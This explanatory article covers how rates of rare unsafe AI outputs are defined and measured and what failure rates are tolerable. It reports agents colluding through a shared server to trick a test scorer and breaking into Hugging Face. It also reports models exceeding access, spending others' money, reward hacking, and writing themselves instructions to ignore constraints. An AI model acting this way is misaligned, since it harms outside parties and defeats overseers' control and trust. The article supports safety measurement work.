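# Making unsafe AI outputs extremely rare: why rare failures matter and how their rates are measured

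## What an unsafe-output rate is

An unsafe output is a response or action by an AI system that a stated rule counts as a safety failure, such as giving working instructions for making a nerve agent, encouraging a user to attempt suicide, or deleting files that nobody asked it to touch. The unsafe-output rate, or failure rate, is the probability that one use of the system produces such an output. These systems are mostly language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them to refuse dangerous requests, and they now usually do. But people send them billions of requests a day, so a failure too rare to appear in a test of a few thousand requests can still occur in use.

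### One request, many possible answers

A language model can answer the same request differently each time because its text is generated partly at random. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In a process called sampling, software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the ones before it. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, point out that freshly trained models often produce undesirable text, and that later safety training pushes it into the tail of the distribution, where it is improbable but still possible. A model may therefore answer a request safely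 999 times and unsafely on the thousandth.

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), and at temperature 1 it uses the model's own probabilities unchanged. Temperature 0 does not make answers fully repeatable. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small open models twenty times each. For 18 to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the answers varied between refusal, partial help and full help. Counting only the answers at temperature 0, this still happened for 5 to 12% of requests. Larsen attributes this to rounding differences in graphics processors, along with some inconsistency in the model that graded the answers.

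It is less clear whether a higher temperature makes a model less safe on average. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that the share of acceptable answers fell from about 94.6% at temperature 0 to about 92.4% at temperature 1. Larsen found the lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0%, at temperature 1, but suspects this was because the answers were less coherent.

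A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do what the user asked. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round the model's refusal training, and red-teaming is the practice of searching for such prompts, by hand or with another program, before real attackers find them. Models can also give unsafe answers without a jailbreak. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 plainly harmful requests with no jailbreak attached. With a single greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%. Olmo-3-7B, the most robust of the five, went from 0.3% to 17.9%.

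### Elicitation probability and failure rate

Randomness thus enters in two places. Users send different requests, and the model can answer any one of them in different ways.

Fix a single request $x$ and imagine sampling a very large number of answers to it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the share that shows the unwanted behaviour the elicitation probability of that request; write it $p(x)$. Now let $D$ be the input distribution, meaning the range of requests the system receives together with how often each occurs. The failure rate is the average of $p(x)$ over $D$:

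$$p = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,p(x)\,] = \sum_x D(x)\,p(x)$$

A request that makes up 2% of traffic and leads to an unsafe output one time in 1,000 adds 0.02 × 0.001 to the overall unsafe-output rate, or two unsafe outputs per 100,000 uses.

Safety engineers used this formula well before language models existed. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives it for the software that protects an industrial plant, where the result is called the "probability of dangerous failure on demand". That software is deterministic, so under fixed conditions each input either always causes a failure or never does, and the only uncertainty is which input will come next. For a language model, $p(x)$ can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

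Two different systems can therefore have the same rate. Suppose model A has $p(x)$ = 1/10,000 for every request, while model B always fails on a set of requests that makes up one use in 10,000 and never fails on anything else. Both have a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and in a million uses each will produce about 100 unsafe outputs. A test that draws 1,000 requests from ordinary traffic and samples one answer to each cannot distinguish them, because for either model the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%.

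If a tester samples each of those 1,000 requests 1,000 times, Model A will produce about 100 failures among the million answers. Model B will produce none unless one of its bad requests is among the 1,000. The chance of that is still 9.5%, so the extra 999,000 samples don't make B's fault any easier to find. To find it, the tester has to search across requests, which is what red-teaming does.

The fixes differ too. Once developers know which requests B fails on, they can train the model on them or block them. A's failures aren't tied to particular requests, so developers need something that acts on every answer, such as an output filter or a vote among several samples. Voting would not help with B. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern on arithmetic word problems, where a majority vote over more samples removed the scattered errors but not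 the ones that particular inputs repeatedly caused. In one family of problems, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors occurred with a single value, the fraction 2/7. These were wrong sums, not unsafe answers, but they show that B-like behaviour is real. The results of Angell and colleagues, with low but non-zero probabilities on a great many requests, look more like A. Real systems presumably fail in both ways.

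### The average and the worst input

The failure rate is an average, and it leaves open how bad the worst request is. For model A the worst request fails one time in 10,000, like all the others; for model B it fails every time. Jones and colleagues separate three quantities that bear on this. The worst-query risk is the largest $p(x)$ among $n$ requests drawn from the distribution. The behaviour frequency is the share of requests whose $p(x)$ exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of one half, that is zero for A and 1 in 10,000 for B. The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one unsafe output when each of the $n$ requests gets one answer:

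$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(1 - p(x_i)\bigr)$$

Over 10,000 random requests, the chance of at least one unsafe output is about 63% for A. For B, that chance is 100% if the draw includes a bad request and 0% if it doesn't, and about 63% of draws include one.

The worst input matters most when someone is looking for it. Anyone who learns one of B's bad requests can get an unsafe answer whenever they like, while getting one from A would take 10,000 tries on average.

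### What has to be fixed before a rate means anything

A claim that a model "fails 0.1% of the time" means nothing without a specified unit, input distribution, definition of failure and judge (the person, rule or model that decides whether an output is unsafe).

The unit of an unsafe-output rate is what the rate counts, such as responses, conversations, users or hours of operation. Developers use different units within a single document. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied that model, describes standard tests that check whether the final response of a conversation breaks policy. For simulated mental-health conversations, it reports the share of all the model's messages that comply with policy. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 counts single prompts in one test and, in another, whole conversations in which the model behaved appropriately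 throughout.

The unsafe-output rate can vary by orders of magnitude depending on the inputs. OpenAI built many of its test sets from cases that earlier models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. In Anthropic's test of clearly harmful prompts, Fable 5.1 without any added instructions gave a harmless response to 94.67% of them, a failure rate of 5.33%. If one request in 1,000 in ordinary use resembled those prompts, and the model never failed on the rest, the rate over all requests would be about 5 in 100,000. The one in 1,000 is an invented figure, because outsiders don't know the real share. The system also has to stay fixed for rates to be comparable. On Anthropic's own chat site, where the company's standing instructions precede each conversation, the same model scored 99.53%, a failure rate about one-eleventh as high.

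The rate also depends on which outputs count as unsafe. In Larsen's most detailed study of a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, 5.9% of answers complied fully with the harmful request and another 10.9% gave limited information with caveats, so the failure rate is 5.9% or 16.8% depending on whether partial answers count as failures. Anthropic grades strictly to catch more kinds of failure. It flagged a reply that declined to name an injection dose but then described in detail how to make injecting safer, and it also flagged many replies that actively discouraged drug use.

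The judge applies the definition, and judges disagree or make mistakes. When Larsen replaced one grading model with another on the same answers from Llama, the share of requests with inconsistent answers dropped from 32% to 27.3%. Crude judges can be far less accurate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test that sampled 100 answers to each request and used a judge that looked only for refusal phrases. The judge counted at least one answer to every request as a success, but some of those answers were incoherent strings of words related to the request.

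*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a fully specified rate. The unit is one response. The inputs are real ChatGPT conversations, cut off at a randomly chosen user message, from people who allow OpenAI to use their data. The paper excludes business accounts and conversations with file attachments. It defines 20 categories of misbehaviour and uses a fixed grading prompt for each to judge the responses. Measured this way, GPT-5.4 engaged in "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the reward signal used in training, in 35.2 of every 100,000 responses.

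### Converting between units

Take a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per response and a conversation with 20 responses. The probability that at least one of them is unsafe is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{20} \approx 0.002$$

or about 1 in 500. A user who has 50 such conversations in a year receives 1,000 responses and has a 9.5% chance of meeting at least one unsafe output. A service that sends 1,000 responses an hour will produce one every ten hours on average.

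The hourly figure can be calculated from the average rate alone. The other two also assume that every response has the same chance of failing and that failures are independent, meaning one unsafe response makes another neither more nor less likely. If failures instead clustered so that all 20 responses in a conversation were unsafe whenever one was, the rate per conversation would be 1 in 10,000, the same as the rate per response. Depending on how failures cluster, the same per-response rate could mean that anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 conversations contain an unsafe response.

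There is good reason to expect clustering, since Zhao notes that earlier turns shape later prompts and that requests share users, documents and server conditions. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) counts signs of distress in users, not unsafe replies, but it reports both users and messages. About 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If such messages were spread randomly across users, the average user would have to send about seven messages a week to produce both figures. The average user probably sends more than that, so these messages are probably concentrated in fewer people, as one would expect of an illness. The same page reports possible suicidal planning or intent in 0.15% of users and suicidal ideation or intent in 0.05% of messages, but these figures can't be compared in the same way because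 the user figure counts only explicit indicators and the message figure includes implicit ones.

Outputs are also probably not all equally likely to be unsafe. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that the company's safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. A model that points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide may respond worse many messages later. A rate measured on short chats would then understate the risk in long ones.

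Converting a rate over many attempts into a rate per attempt is even riskier. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% success rate within 15 attempts per scenario for indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the system reads. That could mean a 0.6% chance of success on every attempt in every scenario, or equally that the attack always succeeds in 8.5% of scenarios and never in the others. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* likewise notes that its own figures for success within 100 tries do not estimate the probability of failure per response.

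### Reliability, safety and security

Zhao distinguishes three properties that an unsafe-output rate can conflate. Reliability is the sustained performance of a required service under stated conditions, safety is freedom from intolerable harm, and security is protection against threats, including deliberate attack. A chatbot can be unreliable without being dangerous, for example if it often gets train times wrong. It can also avoid all unsafe text by refusing every request, which makes it useless. Anthropic's figures show a mild version of this tension in Fable 5.1, which handled harmful prompts better with added instructions but also refused 0.34% of harmless ones, compared with none without the instructions.

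The failure rate is a measure from reliability engineering applied to safety. It fits security less well because it assumes a distribution of inputs, and an attacker chooses the inputs. OpenAI's tests against adaptive attackers therefore set a number of attempts and count the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

### Nines

Engineers often state very high success rates by counting nines. A system that succeeds 99.9% of the time has three nines, and one that succeeds 99.999% of the time has five. Over a million requests, Kim and colleagues note, the first fails 1,000 times and the second 10 times. Each added nine divides the failures by ten, but the last few barely change the success percentage. Two of the models Kim and colleagues tested on one family of arithmetic problems both succeeded more than 99.9% of the time, yet one failed 2.4 times as often as the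 other (0.0614% against 0.0254%).

The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses. In an example from Angell and colleagues, a system with six nines, or a failure rate of one in a million, answers a million queries a day and so produces one harmful output a day on average. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is only about 63%, because some days have two or more and others have none. The expected count and this probability are nearly equal only when the expected count is well below one.

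A count of nines, like any other rate, depends on its denominator. OpenAI reports 99.99% robustness per attack for Astra, or four nines, on tests in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions. Anthropic's 94.67% per harmful prompt has one nine, but under the invented traffic mix above it would become 99.995% per request, which has four.

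## The argument that rare failures still matter

The case for making some unsafe outputs extremely rare combines three claims. People use AI systems so often that even a tiny failure rate produces failures. Some failures cause irreversible damage. And a failure rate that looked tiny in testing may be higher in use. If all three hold for a kind of failure, its rate has to be far lower than an ordinary test could confirm. Each claim faces serious objections, most of which hold for only some kinds of failure.

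### Scale

According to 2025 reports, ChatGPT receives about 2.5 billion messages a day. If one response in a million were unsafe, it would produce about 2,500 unsafe responses daily. For a service of that size, the table gives the expected number of failures, $np$, and the chance of at least one, $1-(1-p)^n$, assuming one response per message and independent failures.

| Failure rate | Expected failures per day | Chance of at least one in a day | Expected failures per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
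|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2,500 | ~100% | 912,500 | ~100% |
| 1 in 2.5 billion | 1 | 63% | 365 | ~100% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0025 | 0.25% | 0.91 | 60% |
| 1 in 100 trillion | 0.000025 | 0.0025% | 0.009 | 0.9% |

The length of time matters as much as the failure rate. At a rate of one in a trillion, a failure is very unlikely on any given day but more likely than not over a year. If failures clustered, the chance of at least one would be lower, because an average of one failure a day could mean 700 at once every 700 days.

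A large number of failures does not by itself show that a service is dangerous. A service with ten times as many users has ten times as many failures, but it also gives ten times as much help, and each user's risk is the same. Suppose an average use provides benefit $b$, and a failure has probability $p$ and does harm $h$. The expected benefit then exceeds the expected harm whenever $b > ph$, however large the number of uses $n$ is. This reasoning works when harms add up and fall on the people who get the benefit. It does not hold when one failure can injure many people who never used the service, or do damage that no amount of ordinary help would make up for. At large scale a failure is likely to happen, and whether that is acceptable depends on how severe the failure would be.

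Another objection is that $np$ counts unsafe outputs, which seldom do harm without further steps. Someone who obtains instructions for a nerve agent still has to want to use them, buy the ingredients, survive the synthesis and release the product. Many people who ask are curious, writing fiction or testing the model. If $q$ is the share of unsafe outputs that lead to harm, the expected number of harmful events is $npq$. For illustration, if $q$ were one in a million, 2,500 unsafe responses a day would lead to one harmful event about every 400 days.

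This is a good objection for information that is hard to use or easy to find elsewhere. It is much weaker for text that can harm the reader directly, such as a message encouraging a suicidal person. It fails almost completely for agents, which are language models that can run commands, browse the web or change files on their own. When an agent deletes a database, the output is itself the harm, so $q$ is close to 1. The value of $q$ also varies from person to person. Someone who tries 500 times for a dangerous answer is more likely to get one, and presumably more likely to use it, than someone who asks once, so multiplying the average $p$ by the average $q$ understates the danger.

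For the very worst outcomes there is a further reason to doubt simple multiplication. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, a group that studies how to estimate such risks, argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for a system to take by chance. An unlucky draw of tokens can produce a careless sentence, but it is hard to see how it could produce a working plan for mass harm. The group worries instead about a system that sometimes deliberately chooses such an action. That system would behave catastrophically far more often than chance would predict, though still rarely enough to go unnoticed in a test. The rate of small slips would therefore be the wrong basis for estimating the risk of large disasters.

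### Severity

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) sets the goal of avoiding "even a single catastrophic failure while in deployment". The system must also do its intended task well on average, so a model that refuses everything does not qualify. The paper assumes that people can recognise a catastrophe when they examine an output, but that examining every output is too expensive. Paid reviewers might check a few tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not the hundreds of millions produced in use.

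In 2021, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, distinguished between low-stakes and high-stakes situations in alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He called a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions. They care instead about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. Developers can tolerate a bad decision because they can see it and train against it before the damage adds up. In a high-stakes situation, a few decisions can do serious damage before anyone corrects them.

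On this account the same output can be low-stakes for a developer who corrects it within a day and high-stakes for one who takes a year. If a service has $n$ uses a day, its failures cost $h$ each and correction takes $T$ days, the harm done before the correction is

$$n \times T \times p \times h$$

At 2,500 failures a day, 17,500 occur if a fix takes a week, and 225,000 if it takes 90 days. Either number may be bearable if the failures are rude replies, but not if each one causes a death.

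The Alignment Research Center sets a much higher threshold. It calls a behaviour catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world, and gives the destruction of all life on Earth as an example. It classes a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian as undesirable but not catastrophic. By that standard, hardly any of the unsafe outputs that developers now count in their tests are catastrophic, and even some that could kill someone are not. A company may reasonably set a lower threshold, but it should say what that threshold is, because the argument for extreme rarity applies only to outputs above it.

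Most failures fall below any such threshold. Chatbots insult people, misjudge jokes, give clumsy advice or refuse reasonable requests. Developers learn of these failures from complaints and monitoring, and can retrain the model or add a rule. Requiring a rate of one in a billion for these failures would waste effort that could go to worse problems, and average performance is the right thing to measure. The objection from correctability therefore succeeds for failures that are mild, visible and reversible.

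The condition people most easily take for granted is that failures will be visible. OpenAI uses AI judges to search for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, and found that these were roughly twice as likely as others to contain violations of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Users seemed unable to notice some of the violations the judges identified, so they could not have complained about them. Even a quick correction also cannot undo harms such as a death or the publication of someone's private records.

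### From testing to use

A model can have a very low measured failure rate and still behave catastrophically. The Alignment Research Center gives three reasons why this can happen even after an intensive search for failures. Users may try inputs that the testers never considered. Some users will search for failures on purpose, with more resources than the testers had. And an intelligent system may avoid acting badly when it suspects it is in training.

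In the simplest case, the failure rate rises without anyone trying to make the model fail. Suppose one kind of request makes up 0.1% of traffic and leads to an unsafe output one time in 1,000, while the model never fails on anything else. The overall rate is one in a million. If the product becomes popular with a new group of users and such requests grow to 1% of traffic, the rate rises to one in 100,000 without any change in the model. This is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system met in testing and those it meets in use. The Alignment Research Center warns that distribution shift can make an estimate from a fixed distribution highly uninformative about what will happen in practice.

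Repeating a single request has a similar effect. If a request has an elicitation probability of one in 1,000, a user who asks once will almost certainly get a safe answer, but a user who asks about 700 times has an even chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. At 3,000 tries, the chance is 95%. Software can easily automate the repetition, as Angell and colleagues did when they drew 10,000 samples per request.

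People who search for failures can cause even more of them by sharing what they find. A jailbreak might work half the time but be worded so oddly that nobody would type it by accident, so it adds almost nothing to the measured rate. If someone posts it online and 10,000 people a day try it, it produces about 5,000 unsafe outputs a day. On a service with 2.5 billion messages a day, that adds two failures per million messages, twice the background rate in the earlier example. The Alignment Research Center notes that people often jailbreak AI systems shortly after release, despite the developers' efforts.

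A system could also pass its tests simply because its failures are rare. The organisation points out that an AI system typically spends more time in use than in training, so a small, constant probability of acting badly can go unnoticed in training and still cause failures in use. If one output in ten million is a failure, a million test samples have only a 9.5% chance of including one, while 2.5 billion messages a day would include about 250.

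The shift between testing and use can also make tests overstate the failure rate. Developers choose difficult requests and often switch off safeguards to see what the model does without them, so a high failure rate in a test may correspond to a very low one in ordinary use. This is a sound objection for familiar kinds of failure, because the developer knows what the dangerous requests look like and has tested more of them than users will send. It is weak for failures that nobody anticipated, because a test can be much harsher than real use on the inputs it contains and still leave out the one that causes the failure.

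### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators have described the incident in unusual detail, so it is a useful check on the argument and the objections. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to be isolated from other systems, and left out its products' safeguards to see the models' full ability.

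METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how OpenAI's agents tried to cheat on a test. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and OpenAI gave its investigators over a thousand transcripts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, some with tasks that turned out to be impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, agents found that they could leave one another messages on an internal server meant for installing software. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, aiming to trick the program that scored the test. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

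The damage was serious but limited. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from controlling a single server process to having administrator-level access in several of the company's systems. Hugging Face could replace stolen passwords and keys, and OpenAI rebuilt its own affected systems, but the copying of private data can't be undone. The incident was not a catastrophe in the Alignment Research Center's sense, but it showed that an agent's failure can harm an outside company without further human action, which answers the objection that unsafe outputs are only text.

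The claim that developers can correct failures afterwards holds up less well. OpenAI's timeline shows agents leaving messages on the server in mid-May. Around May 26 an internal team observed some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' heavy activity brought the server down on July 4. OpenAI took it offline the next day and removed some of the weaknesses, and testing resumed on July 7. The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, and the intrusion ended when Hugging Face cut off their access. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face had announced it publicly.

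Warnings had come early enough, but the people who saw them did not understand them. After July 20, OpenAI blocked the test and then shut down the model that had driven most of the attack. Such corrections help with the next incident.

OpenAI's best reply is that other barriers would have stopped the agents in a real product. The main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure dropped more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software used in production. OpenAI also ran a second model that reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried.

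These results are the incident's strongest support for the objection from other barriers. They lower $p$, but the scale argument still applies at the lower rate. A 100-fold reduction adds two nines. If customers run agents on equally tempting tasks more than 100 times as often as OpenAI did in the test, the expected number of attacks is at least as high as before. Customers' tasks are probably less tempting, since few customers set impossible hacking problems, but nobody has published figures on how much less.

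The failure rates of separate barriers can be multiplied together only if the barriers fail independently. Here the agents had no direct connection to the internet, but every sandbox could reach the same software server, which had flaws that nobody knew about. Through that server, the agents could communicate with each other and get out. OpenAI concluded that no organisation should assume any single control is fully robust, and that each aim needs several independent controls. In a separate statement, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said it expected many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. The people who run those models may not add the barriers that OpenAI relies on.

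OpenAI's "outlier scenario" is also a case of distribution shift. OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models trained to work persistently for long periods, and messages from other agents. Impossible tasks had a large effect. No model has ever solved 22% of the tasks in the test (198 of 898), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as another to come up there. The presence of other agents also had an effect. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began quickly joined in. Testing agents one at a time could not have revealed this.

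If "tens of thousands" means between 20,000 and 90,000 agents, then the 700 attackers were between 0.8% and 3.5% of them. This percentage applies only to this test, which was run with safeguards removed and in which more than a fifth of the tasks were apparently impossible. The agents also drew one another in, so the 700 failures were not independent and in some respects amount to a single event. Estimating how often such an event happens would require the number of comparable test runs in which it did not happen. OpenAI has not published that number, and METR's investigation did not cover whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern.

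### OpenAI's published cases

After the break-in, OpenAI began to publish other cases in which its models had acted without permission. There were 19 by October 16, 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Their severity varies widely. In one, a user asked for a sourced list of lakes above a certain size. The model worked out the correct answer, then uploaded a file to the internet without asking so that it would have something to cite (IT-Online, 2026, *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*). In another, which OpenAI marked as critical, a model got round the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data (Forlini, 2026). It carried on even though its written reasoning several times included the question of whether this was ethical.

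In a third case, which falls somewhere between these, a model found the details of a cryptocurrency wallet online and used someone else's money to complete a task, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Nobody died in any of these cases, and an owner can be repaid or a file taken down, so they give some support to the view that most failures are mild enough to correct.

Correction can also be slow to start. All four cases that OpenAI added in mid-October happened in June, and the company did not know about three of them until August or September. It discovered the June 26 wallet payment in September. In the hospital case, an automated grader, another AI model that scored the work, marked some of the responses as correct. Training on such scores can make the behaviour more likely, so an unnoticed failure may also become more common. OpenAI says it has since improved its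 grading and extended its monitoring to all traffic of this kind in training and testing.

These cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate. According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI "misalignment" incidents after Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI said that the reports describe individual instances and are not evidence of how often its models misbehave. The company also said that its first disclosures were not a comprehensive account. According to IT-Online, it prioritizes new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. The reports may therefore leave out common, well-known failures, and are likely to include strange events that happened only once.

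OpenAI identified 27 summaries in which an unreleased model had inserted instructions to itself, including instructions to disregard its normal constraints. The model wrote the summaries in order to continue a long task. The coverage of the case doesn't give the total number of summaries, so the failure rate can't be calculated from it. The rate would be one in 10,000 if the model had written 270,000 summaries, and one in a million if it had written 27 million.

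Larger collections of cases do not show how often models misbehave. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. The difference reflects how much detail each company had published in the documents that METR searched, so it is not evidence that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often.

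Some failure rates have a known denominator, but they come from tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In its tests, Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat 7.8% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, tried to cheat 12.6% of the time. Both rates are more than 70,000 times one in a million, but they are weak evidence of how often the models fail when a customer asks for help with a spreadsheet.

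Without the denominator, nobody can work out from the cases how many such events to expect next year, or whether a newer model is safer. But a single well-documented case proves that a failure is possible, and if that failure must never happen, the case also shows that the safeguards fell short.

### What a lower rate costs

The remaining objection is that, even if the points so far are right, preventing rare failures may not be worth the harmless answers lost. Almost any method of making a model safer also makes it refuse some harmless requests, and these vastly outnumber the others. Suppose a filter catches every unsafe answer but wrongly blocks one harmless answer in 1,000. With 2.5 billion messages a day and a failure rate of one in a million, it would block about 2.5 million harmless answers to stop 2,500 unsafe ones, or 1,000 for each. The people turned away would include nurses asking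 about doses, programmers repairing security flaws and people in distress, and some of them could come to harm because they got no answer. The Alignment Research Center notes that in a high-stakes situation, filtering a system's output might itself be catastrophic if there is no safe action to fall back on.

With these numbers, the filter is justified if one unsafe answer does more harm than 1,000 unnecessary refusals. An insulting answer does not do that much harm. But suppose one in a million answers containing a usable nerve-agent recipe led to an attack that killed 1,000 people. Each such answer would cause an expected 0.001 deaths, which most people would probably consider worse than annoying 1,000 users, though the comparison would be much closer if some of those users had medical emergencies.

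The trade-off between safety and quality also varies. Ziegler and colleagues filtered a program that wrote the next sentence of a story, and counted a sentence in which a character was injured as a "catastrophe". They set the filter so strictly that it rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences. Human raters still preferred the filtered program's sentences over unfiltered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

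The strict filter had so little downside because a story can continue in many acceptable ways, and when the filter rejected one sentence the program wrote another. A chatbot that helps with a poem or a holiday plan has the same freedom. But a doctor who asks for the lethal dose of a drug needs one specific answer, and can't get it if the filter blocks it. The objection is therefore weak where many different answers would be useful, and strongest in fields such as medicine and computer security, where the answer that helps nearly everyone who asks would also help an attacker.

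## How rare is rare enough

No method brings a failure rate to zero, and each reduction costs some harmless answers, so a developer has to choose a rate to tolerate. The calculation runs backwards from harm. Let $H$ be the number of harmful events a year that people would accept, $n$ the number of messages a year, $s$ the share of messages on the dangerous subject, and $q$ the chance that an unsafe output leads to harm. The tolerated failure rate for a request on that subject is

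$$p_{\max} = \frac{H}{n\,s\,q}$$

ChatGPT reportedly receives 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 9.1 × 10¹¹ a year. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people accept one harmful event a year, 1 message in 10,000 concerns a dangerous subject, and 1 unsafe output in 1,000 leads to harm. The service then receives about 91 million messages on that subject a year. Since 1,000 unsafe outputs cause one harmful event on average, the tolerated rate is 1,000 unsafe outputs per 91 million of these messages, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

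Over all messages, the same target is about one unsafe output in 910 million. This per-message target is $H/(nq)$, which doesn't depend on $s$, so developers can set it without knowing how common dangerous requests are. But they need $s$ to set a pass mark for a test made up of dangerous requests.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Value used | Tolerated rate if ten times lower | Tolerated rate if ten times higher |
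|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted harmful events a year | 1 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Messages a year | 9.1 × 10¹¹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Share on the dangerous subject | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Chance that an unsafe output leads to harm | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

If all four values are wrong by a factor of ten in the same direction, the answer could be as strict as one in 900 million or as loose as one in nine. Developers know their own message counts, but such errors in the other three values could still produce answers that span a millionfold range.

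The hardest value to estimate is probably $q$. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected harm from cyberattacks as the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm per success. They break an attack into steps that must all work, and multiply the probabilities of the steps. Three steps with a 1 in 10 chance each would give a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. If a more capable model doubled the chance at every step, $q$ would rise eightfold, and the tolerated rate would fall eightfold even if users' requests stayed the same.

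Anterola and colleagues also subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. If 1 in 2,000 would-be attackers would succeed without AI and 1 in 1,000 succeed with the model's help, the model is responsible for half of the successes, so the tolerated rate doubles.

One event a year is only an average, so someone who wants at most a 1% chance of any event in a given year has to set $H$ at about 0.01. That lowers the tolerated rate in the example to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. The developer also has to divide $H$ among all the dangerous subjects and all the ways the system can fail. Aircraft engineers faced the same problem in the 1960s.

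### Tolerances in other industries

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes how manufacturers can show that an airliner's systems are safe enough. The more severe a failure's effects, the rarer it has to be. A failure that causes passengers some physical discomfort may occur up to about once in 1,000 flight hours. A catastrophic failure, which would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft, must have a probability on the order of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour or less.

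The one-in-a-billion limit comes from British regulators' work on Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of them, which gave a limit of $10^{-7}$ per flight hour for all systems together. Checking every hazard against this total was impractical, so they assumed that there were at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, $10^{-9}$. The limit therefore applies to each condition separately and depends on two round-number assumptions.

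The numerical limit is only part of the requirement. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is, and engineers have to check that failures they treat as independent are in fact independent. The FAA warns that meeting the limit is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electrical and electronic systems that shut down machinery or industrial plants in an emergency, also starts from tolerable risk. The commission's overview, IEC (2022), explains the method. Engineers estimate how often an accident would happen without the safety system and compare that with the frequency society accepts. The gap determines which of four safety integrity levels (SILs) the safety function must meet. A SIL 1 function reduces the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a SIL 4 function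 by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. A SIL 4 function that acts only on demand may therefore fail at most once in 10,000 demands. If an accident would kill one person every 10 years, a SIL 1 function with a reduction factor of 80 would cut that to one death every 800 years.

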